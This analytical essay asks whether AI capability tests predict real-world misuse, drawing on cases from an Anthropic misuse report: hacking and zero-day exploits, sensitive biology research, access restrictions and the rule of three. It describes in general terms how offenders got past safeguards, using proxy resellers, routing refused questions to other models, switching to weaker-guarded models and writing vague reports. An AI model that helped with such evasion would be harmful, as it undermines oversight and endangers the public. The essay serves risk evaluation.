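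Outside testers reached a similar view of the model's strengths. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. However, Tom Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that results depended heavily on how well people directed the models and checked their work. A test of the model alone may therefore understate what an expert could do with it and overstate what a beginner could do.

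### What hackers did with the models they could get

Every hacking case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is odd when compared with the system cards.

| Model | Hacking ability in Anthropic's tests | Who could use it | Hacking cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Highest of these models | A small number of partners | None reported |
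| Fable 5 | Same underlying model, with most hacking help blocked | General public | None reported |
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Much lower than Mythos 5 | General public | Several on Opus models |
| Sonnet 5 | Lower than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | General public | Some on Sonnet models |

Anthropic matches safeguards to ability, according to the system card for Sonnet 5, which is also one source for the company's ranking of the abilities in the last three rows. The models with the highest scores have the fewest cases because high scores lead developers to restrict access. A comparison of scores and cases across models would therefore wrongly suggest that dangerous abilities prevent misuse.

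The most important prediction came from Epoch AI, which expected that wide access to Mythos-level abilities would force companies to fix flaws much faster or face many more successful attacks. Anthropic didn't give the public unrestricted access to Mythos, so the absence of a wave of Mythos attacks neither confirms nor refutes this prediction.

Publicly available models allow a fairer comparison. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as a notable jump in hacking ability. Some offenders began to build more advanced exploits with AI around that time, as we would expect if tests of exploit building predict misuse.

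The clearest sign would be a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The criminals' exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group linked to AI in May 2026 was a zero-day. It let attackers who had a valid username and password get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan and may have stopped them before they used it.

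This case supports the test evidence that AI could help with such exploits, but it can't show whether any particular test score predicted the misuse, because Google didn't identify the model. The group may also have caused no damage with the exploit.

Two of Anthropic's cases are more informative because the company knows its own models were involved. The French-speaking activist it calls GTG-50029 used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. GTG-10007, the group that included two Chinese undergraduates, had AI agents search network equipment software for flaws. One of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab.

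Tests had therefore pointed to a type of misuse that did appear. They were a poorer guide to what most hackers would want, since the banned accounts described earlier were mostly used to get help with malware and avoiding detection. Anthropic argues that AI adds more risk by speeding up every stage of an attack than by producing exploits on a large scale. An index built mainly from exploit tests could rise sharply while the help most offenders receive changes little.

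### Biological tests and working scientists

In biology, it is harder to judge whether the tests predict misuse because there is no known attack to compare them with. Anthropic says its tests clearly put Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance for its newer models. The September 2026 report describes five cases involving both older and newer models.

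| Research | Claude's part | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya spread more easily | None at first; later, editing of research results | Blocked the grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Mainly clerical help, from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the researcher off stronger models |
| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the work focused on weakening a virus |
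| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

The limited help in the bird flu case fits the test results. But this is weak confirmation, because Anthropic's investigators already knew roughly what the two models could do and so had reason to expect limited help. A stronger check would be to have outside biologists assess the conversations without knowing which model had produced them.

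The smallpox-family case suggests that newer models can do more. Opus 5 supplied the application's central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan, which is well beyond clerical work. Anthropic doesn't report how good the application was, so the model may have saved an expert a week of writing or produced a plan no laboratory would use.

Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to prevent novices from making known biological weapons, but the users in the last two cases were trained scientists working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The filters let most of their requests through by design. Pre-deployment tests that measure only whether a novice could follow a recipe for a known weapon would also have missed these users.

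Anthropic reports neither intent to harm nor injuries in these cases. The cases are evidence that people at institutions of concern want to use Claude for sensitive research and will hide who they are to do so. They can't show how likely that research is to lead to an attack, whatever the model's test score.

Five selected cases can't show how common such research is. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It didn't say how many of the others were as worrying as the five it described.

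### Why the strongest models barely appear

Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Good safeguards could explain this, but so could restricted access, undetected misuse or too little time for cases to appear.

The best evidence for the safeguards comes from what appears to be the one exception. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities by collecting its answers, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. This is direct evidence that Fable's safeguards changed what a determined user did, though they didn't end the project.

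According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested Fable's safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But those safeguards could also hide misuse. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, so a hacker who chose Fable could get an answer from Opus and be recorded as having misused Opus. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts such cases.

Restricted access is enough to explain the lack of misuse cases involving Mythos. Only vetted organizations could use it, so an offender would first have had to join one or break into one. At least one criminal tried something similar. As mentioned earlier, GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model and failed. The lack of Mythos cases is therefore a good sign for Anthropic's control of access, but it can't show that the model would be safe in public use.

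Restricted access also limited the use of Fable, though less severely. From July 8, people on many subscription plans had to pay for it with extra credits. That might put off a casual scammer, but not a hacker using a stolen API key.

Missed detection is harder to assess. Investigators get some of their leads from automated checks, so an offender who can fool those checks is more likely to escape notice. The report covers selected cases, so it could also have left out misuse of Fable. Its section on hacking states that the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, but doesn't describe how hard the company looked. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse that Anthropic detects.

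### The rule of three

Fable had been out for less than three months when the report's coverage ended. That alone could explain why it has no cases other than distillation, so the absence of other cases doesn't prove much.

If cases occur at random at a steady monthly rate, the probability of seeing none is:

probability of no cases = e^(−rate × months)

This falls to 5% when the rate multiplied by the number of months is almost exactly 3. Any higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time. The upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore:

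highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ months observed

Fable was released on June 9, 2026, about 2.7 months before the end of August. Even if Anthropic detected every case, finding none in that period would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 cases a month.

The public had access to Fable for about 65 days, or 2.1 months, excluding a suspension that ended on July 1. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of the Amazon researchers' work. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

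| Assumption | Months observed | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable available throughout, every case detected | 2.7 | 1.1 a month |
| Suspension left out | 2.1 | 1.4 a month |
| Suspension left out, and investigators need a month to find a case | 1.1 | 2.7 a month |
| Suspension left out, and investigators find one case in ten | 2.1 | 14 a month |

These limits are for misuse other than distillation. Counting the distillation case would raise the second figure from 1.4 to about 2.2 a month.

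A rate of 1.4 a month is nearly half the reported rate for other Claude models. The report describes at least 27 cases on those models over nine months, excluding distillation, or about three a month. That pace would produce about 6.4 cases in the 65 days when Fable was available. If Fable had no special safeguards and attracted a tenth of all cases, the expected number would be 0.64, and the chance of seeing none would be about 53%. If it attracted half of them, the chance would be 4%.

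The absence of Fable cases is evidence against frequent serious misuse, but the reason may be either good safeguards or that few offenders had tried the new model yet. A year without a case would lower the upper limit on the rate to 0.25 cases a month, provided Anthropic kept looking equally hard and published every case it found.

### Whether small misuse foretells catastrophe

The rule of three is least helpful for catastrophes, which are too rare to show whether a safeguard works. Counting minor misuse instead helps only if minor misuse rises and falls with the risk of a catastrophe.

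Safety managers in factories have argued about a similar idea for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

Critics dispute both Heinrich's numbers and his conclusion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check the figures because Heinrich's original records are not available. A much larger study in 1969 found a different ratio, with ten minor injuries for each serious one. Serious accidents can also have different causes from minor ones, as at the Longford gas plant, where few workers got hurt before the explosion. In the United States, the recorded rate of workplace injuries has fallen much faster than the rate of workplace deaths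 since the early 1990s. Some of that gap may exist because companies report fewer minor injuries, but the gap would be hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio.

Heinrich's defenders reply that he was writing about accidents of the same kind. A worker who often slips on an oily floor will sooner or later fall badly, but the number of slips doesn't help predict the risk of an explosion. This narrower claim is much more plausible, and it can be applied to AI with the same limit.

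Small and large hacking attacks often have the same causes. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen login details both to break into individual companies and to reach the customers of large software providers. If small thefts of this kind became more common, a very large one would probably become more likely too.

Very different offenders sometimes get access in the same way. The dating app studio, several of the companies that copied Claude, and some of the virologists all reached Claude through resellers or proxy services that hid their locations. A developer that made those services harder to use would hinder all of them. The number of banned users who get back in is therefore relevant to catastrophic misuse, even if most of them only want to run scams. But it measures only access, and an attacker would also need materials, skill and a motive.

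Even among similar cases, nobody can calculate a ratio of minor cases to catastrophes for AI yet, because no catastrophe has occurred. The rule of three also applies to proportions. If a developer recorded 300 minor cases and no catastrophe, up to one such case in 100 could still lead to a catastrophe (3 ÷ 300).

### Using tests to warn and misuse to check

Unlike records of misuse, tests can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in tests and trials, without waiting for observed misuse. Testers can also give every model the same tasks under the same conditions, whereas observed misuse depends partly on offenders, software and police work, which change from year to year.

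Testers have to imagine what offenders will do, and they miss some tactics. Few test designers would have planned for a platform that sends each refused question to a different company's model, or for hackers who run their attacks on a victim's AI account. Records of misuse include these tactics, along with the mistakes and distractions that stop many offenders from achieving what a model could in theory help them do.

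Developers can also learn what to test from observed misuse. Anthropic's investigators found people using Claude to develop software for missiles, drones and other conventional weapons, a kind of misuse its earlier reports had not covered. Alongside the September report, the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, developed new tests of weapons engineering and of locating targets from small pieces of information. Models are steadily improving at both.

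Test results deserve more weight than a lack of observed misuse in decisions about release, because a model nobody has used yet has no record. After release, observed misuse is better evidence of whether the safeguards work, provided the developer looks for it consistently.

Developers could find out how well pre-deployment tests predict later misuse by publishing a forecast with each system card. It would state how many confirmed cases of each type the company expected in the first six months, and how much effort it would put into looking for them. Changes to safeguards would be especially useful for this. Fable 5.1 lets users look for flaws in source code, as Opus 5 does, but otherwise blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's system card. If that change makes the model more useful to hackers, misuse that involves searching code should rise, while other kinds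 of hacking misuse should stay about the same.
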